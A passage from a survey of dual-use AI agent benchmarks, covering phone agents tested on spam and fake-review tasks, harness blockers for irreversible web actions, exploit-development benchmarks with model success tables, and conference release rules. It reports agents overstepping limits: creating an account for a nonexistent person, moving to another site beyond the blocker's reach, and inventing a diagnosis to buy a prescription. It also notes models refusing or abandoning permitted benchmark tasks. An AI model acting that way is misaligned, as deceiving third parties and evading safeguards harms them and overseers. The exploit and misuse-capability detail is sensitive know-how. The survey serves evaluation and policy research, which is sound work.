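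| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 7 | 319.5 s | $0.215 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 39 | 10 | 271.8 s | $0.0375 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 39 | 0 | 58.2 s | negligible |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 38 | 204.0 s | $0.121 |

The average completion rate was 68.8%, but refusals can change the result a lot, as they did for GPT-5.4. The two open-weight models never refused, although they could recognize some harmful tasks. When the researchers ran a separate test asking models whether a task was harmful instead of telling them to do it, GUI-Owl correctly identified 68.8% of the misuse tasks.

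### Could small open models already automate misuse?

The researchers conclude that three small open models, AutoGLM-Phone, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, may already be capable, fast and cheap enough for automated misuse at scale. The evidence for AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl is fairly good on single, short tasks. Neither model refused any task, and both can run on the attacker's own hardware. Because the sample was only 50 tasks, GUI-Owl's true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere between about 65% and 87%, though even 65% would be enough for most spammers.

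The case for UI-TARS is much weaker because the researchers never ran it on a phone. They used a replay test instead, in which a model sees screenshots from a correct run and predicts each next action. UI-TARS predicted every action correctly in 33.3% of 144 tasks. The researchers set the pass mark at 27% because Seed-2.0-Pro had scored 27.1% in the replay and 78% on the phone. But the replay poorly predicts how models compare on a phone. GUI-Owl beat AutoGLM-Phone by 48.6% to 29.9% in the replay but completed nine fewer tasks on the phone.

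Odysseys gives another reason for doubt. Jang and colleagues report that UI-TARS met all the requirements in only 1.0% of Odysseys tasks, and met 10.0% of the individual requirements. Those tasks are much longer than sending a message or posting a comment, so UI-TARS might still manage many of the phone tasks, though nobody has shown that it can.

The cost and speed figures also need careful interpretation. Each cost per task is the model's cost per step multiplied by thirty, the maximum number of steps. The times appear to be calculated the same way, since all eight model times are exact multiples of 0.3 seconds. If so, they are estimates for a task that uses every permitted step, while the human average of 78 seconds comes from people doing the tasks. A real run could be faster if it took fewer steps, or slower if apps loaded slowly. An agent also counted as "fast enough" if it took up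 to four times as long as a person, which is a lenient standard.

Speed may not matter much, because an agent can work all night. At 58.2 seconds per task, GUI-Owl could attempt about 1,480 tasks a day on one phone, roughly four times as many as a person could do by hand in eight hours. This assumes that the app would let one account do that many, which the experiment could not test. A person approved every action before the phone carried it out and blocked the final one if it would have done harm, so the apps never received the abusive posts and could not respond by deleting them, suspending the account or demanding verification.

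The experiment also included little repetition. Bulk tasks, such as commenting on many posts, counted as successful after two actions, and a person reset the screen between comments. The tasks that depend most on repetition were also among the hardest. In the replay test, AutoGLM-Phone completed only 13.9% of the unfair-competition tasks, which include fake reviews and mass reporting, because they usually require going through more menus than posting a comment does.

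The conclusion is therefore plausible for individual acts of misuse but untested for misuse at scale. To test it at scale, researchers would need apps with realistic defences and permission to attack them. They would have to measure how many posts an agent could publish before it lost its accounts, and compare the agent with the scripts and cheap human labour that a spammer could use instead.

### Protecting live sites during a test

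Odysseys limits harm to live sites through its choice of tasks. The researchers filtered out tasks that needed a login, and designed the rest around searching, reading and comparing. An agent might put a product in a shopping basket, but it has no reason to buy anything. As a result, the benchmark can't measure whether agents complete purchases or submit applications.

ClawBench includes such tasks and blocks the final step:

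1. Before the test, a person completes the task and identifies the request that would make it irreversible, such as the one that places an order.
2. During the test, a browser extension and a monitoring program compare the agent's outgoing requests with that one.
3. When they find a match, they record its contents and block it before it reaches the site.
4. A language model compares the agent's run and the recorded contents with the person's run, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

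The blocker stopped the final request in all 153 runs by people, without interfering with ordinary browsing. Agents triggered it in only 111 of 1,224 runs, mostly because the other runs never reached the final request. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a site, and inspected the 464 that looked most like submissions or payments. They found none that had completed an irreversible action.

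The blocker recognises only the expected final request and lets everything else through. In one task, Qwen 3.5 opened an account for a nonexistent person on Doodle, a scheduling site, before the blocker stopped it from creating a poll. One such account is trivial, but the blocker did not prevent it. Agents also moved to other sites. One was given a rental application on Zillow but instead wrote a contact message on a different site, where the blocker had no request to look for. The researchers therefore promise protection only for the request they have identified, and they leave out tasks that involve several irreversible steps or payments that they cannot safely block.

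The other two studies also included precautions. ScrapeBench's agents identified themselves to websites as an academic research bot and waited two seconds between requests. In the main phone experiment, human approval served in place of a blocker, but in a separate set of case studies the researchers let purchases go through. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a diagnosis, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. In the paper's ethics section, the researchers say they did not interact with third parties who had not consented, which is hard to reconcile with the doctor's involvement.

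All of these precautions depend on the person who runs the test. ClawBench's blocker is part of the harness, and the model has not learned to stop before the last click. Someone who copies the tasks and the agent's instructions can run them without the browser extension, and the order, review or application will then reach the site. Odysseys has no blocker. Even a recreated website, a working copy that researchers run on their own machines, protects real sites only from the test itself, because a model that learns to fill in forms on the copy can then fill them in elsewhere.

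The agent trajectories that Zhang and colleagues released raise the same problem. When a successful run ended at the blocker, the recording includes the whole route to the final request and the details that the agent tried to submit. Someone could train an agent on these recordings almost as well as if the site had received the requests.

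## Coding and security tasks and their use for exploits

An exploit is easier to recognise as an attack than a fake review, but an agent builds an exploit largely with ordinary programming skills. It reads unfamiliar code, works out why a program misbehaves, runs it and tries again. Some benchmarks only require the agent to repair a bug, while others require it to take control of the program.

### From fixing a bug to building an exploit

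An agent that fixes a bug starts from a report of a fault, finds the code responsible and changes it. Reproducing a vulnerability requires much of the same reading, but the agent looks for an input that triggers the fault instead of changing the code. To build an exploit, the agent has to turn that input into control over the program, which requires understanding what happens inside the program while it runs and usually getting past defences designed to stop such attacks.

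A patch can also help an attacker. Once developers publish it, anyone can compare the old and new code to see where the flaw was, and people who haven't installed the patch remain exposed. Security researchers call a flaw that already has a patch an N-day, and one that the developers don't yet know about a zero-day. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the two most demanding benchmarks discussed here, consist of N-days.

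Being good at fixing bugs doesn't make a model equally good at exploiting them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for a family of three models, gives scores for the small model, Luna, and the flagship, Sol. Luna scored almost as high as Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench (62.7% against 64.6%), but less than half as high on ExploitBench (33.2% against 73.5%).

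Exploiting a flaw is also much harder than reproducing it. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 81.8% on CyberGym, which tests reproduction. The same model exploited 13.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym, many of which come from CyberGym, within two hours. Anthropic found a similar gap in an internal test of its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. Given no clues about specific flaws, the model caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials but gained control of what the program executed on only 17 targets.

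### What six benchmarks give the agent

| Benchmark | What it tests | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs | A codebase and a report of a problem | The project's tests pass after the agent's change |
| CyberGym (1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects) | Reproducing vulnerabilities | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input makes the vulnerable program crash |
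| CVE-Bench (40 vulnerabilities) | Exploiting web applications | A web application with a critical flaw, in an isolated environment | The attack does real damage, such as copying a database |
| BountyBench (40 bug bounties in 25 systems) | Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws | A real system, with a separate task for each skill | A pass or fail on each task |
| ExploitGym (898 vulnerabilities) | Building exploits | Source code, a description, a triggering input and a running copy of the program | The agent captures a secret by using the supplied flaw |
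| ExploitBench (41 vulnerabilities) | Every step from reaching the flaw to a full exploit | Source code, a description, the patch and working copies of the program | Up to 16 separate achievements, called flags |

SWE-bench is the least useful of these to an attacker, because its tasks end in repaired code. CyberGym's tasks end in a crash, which can disrupt service if the program is a server but doesn't give the attacker access.

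For the web applications in CVE-Bench and BountyBench, reproducing a flaw may be almost the same as exploiting it. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, describe such attacks as essentially a single step, in which the agent either reads the protected file or doesn't. They also consider these applications much simpler than a browser engine, which is a good reason for researchers to want harder tests. But a model that can only attack badly written web applications could still do a lot of damage, since criminals don't prefer difficult targets. When CVE-Bench appeared in 2025, the best agents exploited up to 13% of its flaws, a figure that is surely out of date.

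BountyBench is unusual in testing attack and repair on the same set of systems. When a model's exploitation score improves, it is hard to tell from that score alone who benefits, but comparing it with the repair score at least shows whether repair is keeping up.

When CyberGym came out in 2025, the best agent reproduced about 20% of its vulnerabilities. Neowin reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, had reached 85.6% by mid-2026. Xiaomi's models have since scored about 95%. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its safety reports because its models score too close to the maximum for the test to be useful for comparing them.

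### How often agents succeeded in ExploitGym

ExploitGym's tasks consist of 520 flaws in everyday programs from 161 projects, 185 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 flaws in the Linux kernel. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and the standard defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

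| Model | Everyday programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total, defences off | Total, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

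The models differed most on the kernel tasks. Kernel flaws are hard to exploit partly because other programs constantly change the memory the attacker needs to predict, and because a crash leaves little evidence of what went wrong. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded more than once. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on these tasks, although it solved fewer tasks overall.

Some low totals understate the models' ability. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may not be entirely due to the model.

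Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A patient attacker with a strong model would therefore do better than the main results suggest.

#### The effect of standard defences

The defences included random placement of programs in memory, hidden values that reveal tampering, and V8's sandbox, which isolates the memory used by a web page's JavaScript. With these defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. All the other models together kept three successes.

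These numbers are more relevant to real attacks than the headline totals, since an attacker normally faces at least some of these defences. They are still approximate. Each model had a single new attempt, and some of the original successes would probably have failed a second time even with the defences off, so the fall may exaggerate the defences' effect. The researchers also did not retry the tasks that a model had failed at first. Adding defences is unlikely to have made many of those solvable, but a model might have solved a few by luck.

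The effect of the defences varied by model and target. With them on, Mythos Preview still had 17 of its 38 successes against V8, but only 25 of 107 against everyday programs. GPT-5.5 still had 8 of 22 against the kernel and 3 of 27 against V8. This is some reason not to assume that a defence that stops one model is a general safeguard.

#### Breaking in through a different flaw

Besides its 157 successes, Mythos Preview captured the secret in 69 tasks through a flaw other than the one supplied, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. Less often, it decided the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

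Agents therefore don't depend completely on the description and triggering input that the benchmark supplies. But the extra flaws may already have been known, because the programs are old versions, which often contain several flaws that developers have since fixed. The agents may have learned about some of these flaws in training.

#### Later scores

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9% of ExploitGym within two hours and 33.7% within six. Its figure for GPT-5.5 was 15.1%, slightly higher than the 13.4% from May, so the two sets of tests are not exactly comparable. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for tasks including exploit development, which did better. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports on its successor, which OpenAI released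 in November to approved users only.

Anthropic describes a slightly different version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, so the same percentage now means fewer exploits. At that size, 48.5% would be about 421 tasks, compared with 157 for the best model six months earlier.

### ExploitBench's graded scale

ExploitGym scores an agent zero whether it never understood the flaw or nearly broke in. ExploitBench instead tracks progress toward an exploit with 16 flags in five tiers. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, and the standard defences stay on. The agent receives the patch but not an input that triggers the bug, so it starts where an attacker would after a public fix.

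The next table lists four of the nine models tested and the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per run, with some reasoning and one action in each turn, and combined the best results of three runs.

| Tier | What the agent has shown | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
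| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | It has limited control inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | It can affect or read memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | It controls what the program executes | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching tier 5 is weak evidence of skill, because the patch shows where the faulty code is. Results for most models drop sharply between tiers 3 and 2, where they have to get out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 21 bugs and ran its own code on 18 of them. GPT-5.5 got only one of the two tier 1 flags, on one bug.

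Even a full exploit in ExploitBench does not give an attacker control of someone's computer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, compare it to taking over one browser tab. To go further, an attacker would have to get past the browser's other protections, which ExploitBench does not test.

A program, not a language model, checks every flag. It runs each submission three times, with new secret values and a different memory layout each time, and the agent must pass all three runs. This check rejected 429 submissions that contained values copied or guessed from an earlier run. It is stricter than an attacker might need, since an exploit that works one time in three could still be worth using against many targets.

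The harness made some difference. Adding prompts that reminded GPT-5.5 to test its work and keep going raised the number of bugs on which it reached tier 3 from 13 to 22. The same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's ordinary coding harness, GPT-5.5 completed one full exploit, in a run that cost $17.80. The average cost of a run also fell from $51 to $10. A good public harness saved money but did little to bring GPT-5.5's results closer to Mythos Preview's.

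Lee and Brumley expected publicly available models to close that gap, and the models did so within about two months. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.5 and 74.2% for Mythos Preview. Sol was generally available, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1, tested without safeguards, produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs.

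### Why defenders and trainers both want partial credit

A security team may receive more reports of flaws than it can fix at once, and a crash alone does not show how dangerous a flaw is. Lee and Brumley suggest giving the reports to an agent and using the tier it reaches to decide which flaws to patch first. If the agent gets no further than a crash on one report but escapes the sandbox on another in the same number of turns, the second flaw needs fixing sooner.

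The reverse inference is much less safe. In several cases, Mythos Preview got further than experienced exploit researchers had thought possible. In one, it carried out a plan that Lee and the author of an existing exploit had privately discussed and rejected as too complex. A low tier today may only mean that the agent isn't good enough yet, so it is a poor reason to leave a flaw unpatched for long.

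Partial credit also gives defenders earlier warning. In the main test, neither Opus 4.7 nor MiniMax M2.7 produced a full exploit, but Opus reached tier 3 on 12 bugs and MiniMax on none. A pass-or-fail test would have scored them equally until one began to succeed. Benchmarks on which models score close to the maximum can also obscure differences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that older benchmarks with this problem made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the difference.

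The same detail makes the scale useful for training, like CyberGym's eight milestones. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task:

**advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group**

If a model has a 1% chance of building a full exploit on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. With a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt in such a group gets zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

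Suppose four attempts capture 2, 5, 5 and 8 of the 16 flags. None is a full exploit, but the average is 5, so training can favour the attempt with 8 flags and discourage the one with 2.

Lee and Brumley present this as an advantage of their design. Their checks always give the same submission the same grade under the same random settings, whereas a language model used as a judge may grade it differently each time, which adds noise to the reward. They also point out that researchers can train and test in the same environment, and they reserve none of the 41 bugs for testing.

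It is unclear how much this would help an attacker. The study tested models but did not train any, and 41 bugs in one program are a narrow basis for learning a general skill. ExploitGym covers far more software. It gives only a pass or fail result, but someone training a model for attacks could leave out its judge and reward the agent for every captured secret, regardless of which flaw it used.

Results from GPT-5.6-Cyber also suggest that training in exploit development transfers unevenly across benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but OpenAI found that Sol did better on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

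### What an attacker gains from these benchmarks

The flaws themselves are mostly already known to attackers. ExploitGym takes them from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz, the Chromium issue tracker and Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays people to exploit the Linux kernel. Every flaw had a patch before it entered the benchmark. ExploitBench uses known V8 bugs.

The original kernelCTF entries would be more useful to an attacker than the benchmark tasks based on them. The original entries include working exploits and detailed explanations. For the benchmark, Wang and colleagues reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw and removed the details of exploitation from the descriptions.

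In other cases the benchmark contains more than its sources do. Some flaws in everyday programs had no public triggering input, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked it by hand. For V8 flaws found by Google's automatic testing, the original inputs were private, so the researchers recovered usable ones from tests that the developers had published with their patches. Anyone who downloads these tasks skips the work of reproducing the flaws. This saves much less work now that agents can reproduce more than 80% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities than it would have when they could reproduce only 20%.

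Neither benchmark gives the agent a working exploit, and ExploitGym does not have one for every task, so an attacker usually still needs a model that can build one. The published runs may be more useful to an attacker. Lee and Brumley released the complete records for the publicly available models. In these records, the models trigger flaws and, on some bugs, gain limited control inside the sandbox. The records presumably also include GPT-5.5's one full exploit. The records they describe as public do not include Mythos Preview's, which contain the 18 most successful cases.

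Even a complete exploit from either benchmark would need more work before a criminal could use it. The attacker has to adapt it to the target's software version, avoid detection, and do something useful after breaking in. Lee and Brumley therefore warn against reading the benchmark scores as the success rate of real attacks.

The value of an exploit also falls as people install the patch. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each V8 bug against the version in current use, including bugs it has already fixed. Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each, or roughly $1,400 per bug fully exploited. At that price, an attacker with a comparable model might prefer to start from the latest patch, while many people are still exposed, rather than work through a benchmark's older bugs.

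The working environments and automatic checks are probably the most valuable parts of these releases. Old software is difficult to rebuild because the other software it depends on keeps changing, which Lee and Brumley describe as a major obstacle for earlier benchmarks. They fixed every component to a particular date so that their environments would keep working. An attacker who wants to exploit one flaw doesn't need 41 such environments, let alone 898, but someone who wants to train a model does need that many, and building them would otherwise take a lot of skilled work.

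It is harder to say how much that training would add to what general models can already do. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for security tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general progress. But *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a security team that trained DeepSeek V4.1 Flash further and reached 211 successes on ExploitGym, nearly 60% more than the original model.

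That implies DeepSeek's model had a little over 130 successes before the extra training, more than GPT-5.5 had in May. If the tests were comparable, six months of general progress enabled a smaller model to outperform one of the two strongest models in the original study, and specialised training then enabled it to outperform the other.

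## How authors and conferences decide what to publish

The researchers who build a benchmark make the first decision about what to release. If they want to present it at a major conference, they also have to follow the rules of the organizers, who expect them both to consider misuse and to share their files.

### The NeurIPS checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a separate section on broader impacts. A year later, NeurIPS (2021) replaced the section with a checklist, let authors discuss possible harms wherever they fitted best in the paper, and allowed a ninth page to make room.

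Two of the 16 questions on the current checklist concern misuse. Ishmam and Marino (2026) reprint all the questions, along with the conference's guidance and their own answers, at the end of *TIMEWARP*, a paper about a web-agent benchmark.

The broader impacts question is whether the paper discusses both the positive and negative effects the work could have on society. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", but they have to explain either of the last two. Under the guidance, negative effects include malicious uses such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. Authors should point out a direct path to harm but need not trace every remote consequence. For example, a paper that improves an image generator should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a faster way to train neural networks in general need not. Most agent benchmarks fall between these two cases.

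The question on safeguards is whether the paper describes measures for responsibly releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. According to the guidance, effective safeguards are difficult to provide, and many papers don't need any. An answer of "not applicable" means the paper poses no such risk.

The safeguards question lists language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. It doesn't mention harnesses, environments or verifiers, so a researcher who reads it literally could easily overlook how useful those three are for training an attacking agent.

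NeurIPS tells its reviewers that a "no" on the paper checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. Reviewers refer a paper to a separate ethics reviewer only if it seems to raise an ethical problem they don't feel able to judge or resolve. Under the 2024 NeurIPS instructions, the ethics reviewer then comments on whether the risk is real and whether the authors have done enough about it. Not penalizing a "no" is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but if authors write "not applicable" without much thought, the process depends on a reviewer noticing the risk they missed.

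### Two answers of "not applicable"

TimeWarp consists of an imitation encyclopedia, news site and shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. Agents search and read these sites and order products from the shop. Ishmam and Marino answered "yes" to the question on broader impacts. For safeguards they answered "not applicable", because to the best of their knowledge the paper poses no misuse risks.

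The authors are probably right that the release adds little to what a spammer or scraper can already do, but they don't explain why they think so. The shop contains about 1.18 million products that earlier researchers had scraped from Amazon, and scraped data is one of the checklist's examples. The paper presents a training method that raised one small open-weight model's success rate from 0.7% to 27.0%. Neither fact makes the benchmark dangerous, since product listings are hardly sensitive and the trained model still failed most tasks. A sentence about each would have shown that the authors had considered them.

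Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave the same answer about a release with a more obvious use for attackers. They showed that a website can often identify the model behind a browser agent from its clicks and timing, and they published their recordings and tracking software. Their answer on broader impacts lists several ways to abuse this, such as choosing an attack that works on a particular model or serving pages that run up the user's bill.

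They nevertheless marked safeguards as "not applicable". They point out that the recordings contain no personal information or exploit code, and that anyone could train similar classifiers from a small number of recordings, so they think restricting access would slow defensive research and do little to stop an attacker.

This argument concerns added capability, and the paper contains some support for it. Collecting all the recordings took three days, and the recordings for a second harness cost $680, so an attacker could probably afford to repeat the work.

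But a defender could repeat it just as cheaply, so judging by the same figures, restricted access probably wouldn't hinder defenders much either. The argument works better if defenders are mostly students and small groups who would give up if they had to fill in an application form. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't show it. The answer also doesn't quite match the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues accept that the technique can cause harm and argue that a safeguard would be pointless, so "no" with the same explanation would have been more accurate.

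Two papers can't show how often authors choose "not applicable", or how often they have good reasons for it.

### The case for publishing

The arguments are more developed in papers about security benchmarks, where the possible harm is harder to ignore. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) published *Cybench*, a set of 40 tasks from four hacking contests, along with their code and the details of all their runs. They did so because their testing "did not reveal significant risks" and because they believed publication would do more to benefit security than to cause harm. Policymakers, AI companies and other researchers wanted to know what agents could do, and a public benchmark would let them track progress and assess new models.

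Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, quote two further arguments from the full Cybench paper. The first is that restrictions may hinder legitimate users more than criminals, who can buy equivalent tools on black markets. The second is that science needs openness, because keeping code secret can make a result impossible for other people to reproduce, though publishing it doesn't guarantee that they will be able to.

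Wang and colleagues justify publishing ExploitGym by arguing that people need realistic measurements to decide how to release models and where to invest in defence. They also point out that exploit development has long been part of security research. By 2026, they could not argue that agents were too weak to matter, because the strongest models they tested had exploited more than a hundred real flaws.

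Wang and colleagues' precautions concern individual flaws. They include only patched flaws, and they promise to report any new flaw that the tests reveal and to withhold the related files until a patch exists or the usual 90 days have passed. They leave the wider ethical question to a discussion among many parties, and they consider their results essential to that discussion.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues published partly because their agents did badly, while Wang and colleagues published partly because theirs did well. If a low score makes a benchmark harmless and a high score makes it important, no result could count against publication. The decision therefore shouldn't rest on the scores. The capability that the files add matters more.

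Measuring agents openly also doesn't always require publishing the benchmark's files. Policymakers mostly need the scores and some reason to trust them. AI companies have to run the tasks but could do so under a private agreement. Independent researchers who want to check the scoring or build on the benchmark have the strongest case for access to the files, and the reproducibility argument applies mainly to them.

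### Objections to publishing

Researchers can't undo a release. They can delete the original files, but other people will have copies, and some of those people may have trained models on them. A decision to withhold something is much easier to reverse. This is a good reason to wait when the risk is unclear, provided the delay doesn't harm defenders much.

It also makes Cybench's first reason a weak basis for a permanent decision. In 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without help. No model solved a task unaided if the fastest human team had needed more than 11 minutes for it, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. The finding of no significant risk applied to those models. Two years later, anyone who had kept the code could connect it to agents capable of exploiting a browser engine.

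Publishing Cybench was not necessarily a mistake. The contest organisers had already released the challenges with detailed write-ups, so the benchmark gave attackers few new solutions. Better models can also make an old release less useful, because they need less help from a specialised harness. Zhang, Perry and colleagues could have argued more carefully by asking what the files would add for someone with a model several years ahead of those tested, though they might well have reached the same decision.

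The argument that attackers have other means is strongest for criminals with money and contacts. A beginner may not know where to buy a tool or be able to afford one, so a free, documented release could help a beginner more. The argument is also stronger for releasing contest solutions that are already online than for releasing hundreds of working environments with automatic scoring.

Coordinated disclosure, a precaution borrowed from ordinary vulnerability research, only partly addresses the risk of publishing exploit benchmarks. Under this practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits for the developer to fix it before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to release a patch and usually waits another 30 before publishing the details. This works because a patch makes the information less valuable. But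 patching software doesn't remove an agent's ability to write exploits, so a benchmark remains useful for training agents even after every flaw in it has been fixed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a skilled attacker could complete an exploit using the record of an agent's unfinished attempt. A benchmark on which agents mostly fail can therefore still help attackers, depending on which records its authors publish.

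### What other researchers chose to release

Happe and Cito looked at how often such arguments appear in research on language models that carry out attacks. They began with two early papers, followed later citations to them, and selected 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. They each labelled the papers independently, then compared labels and resolved the differences.

Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some discussion of ethics, sometimes just a paragraph on possible abuse. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common justification, in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use language models. In 20%, the authors said their prototype was not yet sophisticated enough for real-world use. Three other justifications appeared in two papers each: that the prototype continued existing work, that attackers already used language models, and that publication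 provided transparency.

Papers' discussions of harm did not always match their results. In one paper, the system fully succeeded in multistage attacks on five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded on nine. The paper's ethics section still described the system's potential harm as limited because it had only a few attack capabilities. Happe and Cito recommend that authors base their account of possible harm on their own results, which would prevent this kind of contradiction.

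Ten of the 16 papers released their code and prompts, three published example prompts but no code, and three published neither. (The study's text gives the total as 15 in places, apparently because it switches between papers and prototypes.) Fang and colleagues, whose agents attacked websites, were among those who held material back. They judged that the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits, and described their method in general terms without the detailed steps.

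Fifty-three percent of the papers described an isolated test environment as a precaution. Happe and Cito note that such environments typically protect the researchers' own systems. Only three papers offered advice on detecting or repairing the effects of the attacks, which would have supported the claim to be helping defenders.

Happe and Cito lean towards openness. They recommend reporting specific flaws privately but releasing harnesses and prompts, which they compare to the general-purpose attack tools that security professionals already share. Because agents act more independently, they would have a person approve dangerous actions, but a criminal could remove that step as easily as ClawBench's blocker.

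The sample is small, ends in early 2025 and includes only a few benchmarks. Three of the papers are Happe's own, and all three released their code, compared with seven of the other 13. The study is reasonable evidence that researchers in this field know about dual use and usually publish anyway. It doesn't measure whether anyone misused what they published.

### When sharing is a condition of acceptance

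Conferences increasingly require authors to share their artefacts, meaning the code, data and other files behind a paper, so authors aren't entirely free to choose what to publish. The case for sharing them is strong, since a benchmark that nobody else can run is hard to check. But the requirement can conflict with an author's wish to hold something back.

NeurIPS has a track for evaluations and datasets, where many benchmark papers appear. In its 2026 call, NeurIPS required code at submission if a paper's main contribution was something like a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment. Reviewers had to be able to get the files without asking the lead researcher personally, or the organisers could reject the paper without review. Code and data for accepted papers had to be public by the deadline for the final version. NeurIPS warned in its hosting rules that a paper could otherwise be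 removed from the proceedings.

The reviewing guidelines make an exception in rare cases, allowing controlled access to a dataset if ethics or the public interest requires it and an established, efficient process exists for checking applicants. One of their examples describes a dataset for testing child-safety measures and treats missing access controls as a possible ethical problem. The exception does not mention code. Authors can submit a justification for withholding code, but the guidelines tell reviewers to reject papers about evaluation tools unless the justification is convincing.

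NeurIPS both encourages and discourages controlled access. Its Code of Ethics calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but also for access to whatever outsiders need to examine the work. Under the conference's rules, authors who restrict access have to show that their case is exceptional, while those who see no risk can write "not applicable" and publish everything. This gives researchers a reason to play down the risk, although there is no evidence of how many do.

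USENIX Security, a major academic conference on computer security, has more explicit exceptions. Its preliminary call for 2027 requires every paper to include an appendix on open science that describes the artefacts or explains why the authors can't provide them. Acceptance depends on publishing everything that can be public. The permitted reasons for withholding something include licence restrictions, harm to the people studied and "adversarial risk", which the call does not define.

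Authors who can't publish an artefact should still show it to reviewers if possible. The reviewers have to keep it confidential, and the authors have to provide it through anonymous links that don't track who opens them. Without such links, reviewers might have to apply for controlled access under their own names, which would reveal their identities to the authors.

The rules for the 2026 conference were similar. USENIX gave zero-day exploits as an example of something authors might have to keep private for ethical reasons, but still expected them to share the rest of their files. It said it would reject even conditionally accepted papers if authors withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason.

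USENIX Security has since loosened its ethics requirements. For 2026, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors had to attest that they had read the conference's ethics guidelines and considered the ethics of their research. For 2027, authors must write about sharing their files, but an ethics appendix, where they would discuss the harm those files could do, is strongly encouraged and no longer mandatory. The organisers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they expect most work with established methods to need little ethical analysis.

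| | NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, 2026 | USENIX Security, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of possible harm | Checklist answers, with "no" and "not applicable" allowed | Recommended appendix |
| What reviewers receive | Data, and code if the paper's main contribution is a benchmark suite or tool | All artefacts if possible, including ones that will stay private |
| What becomes public | Code and data, by the deadline for the final version | Every artefact that can be public |
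| Accepted reasons for withholding | Ethics or the public interest, in rare cases and for datasets | Licences, adversarial risk, harm to the people studied and similar reasons |

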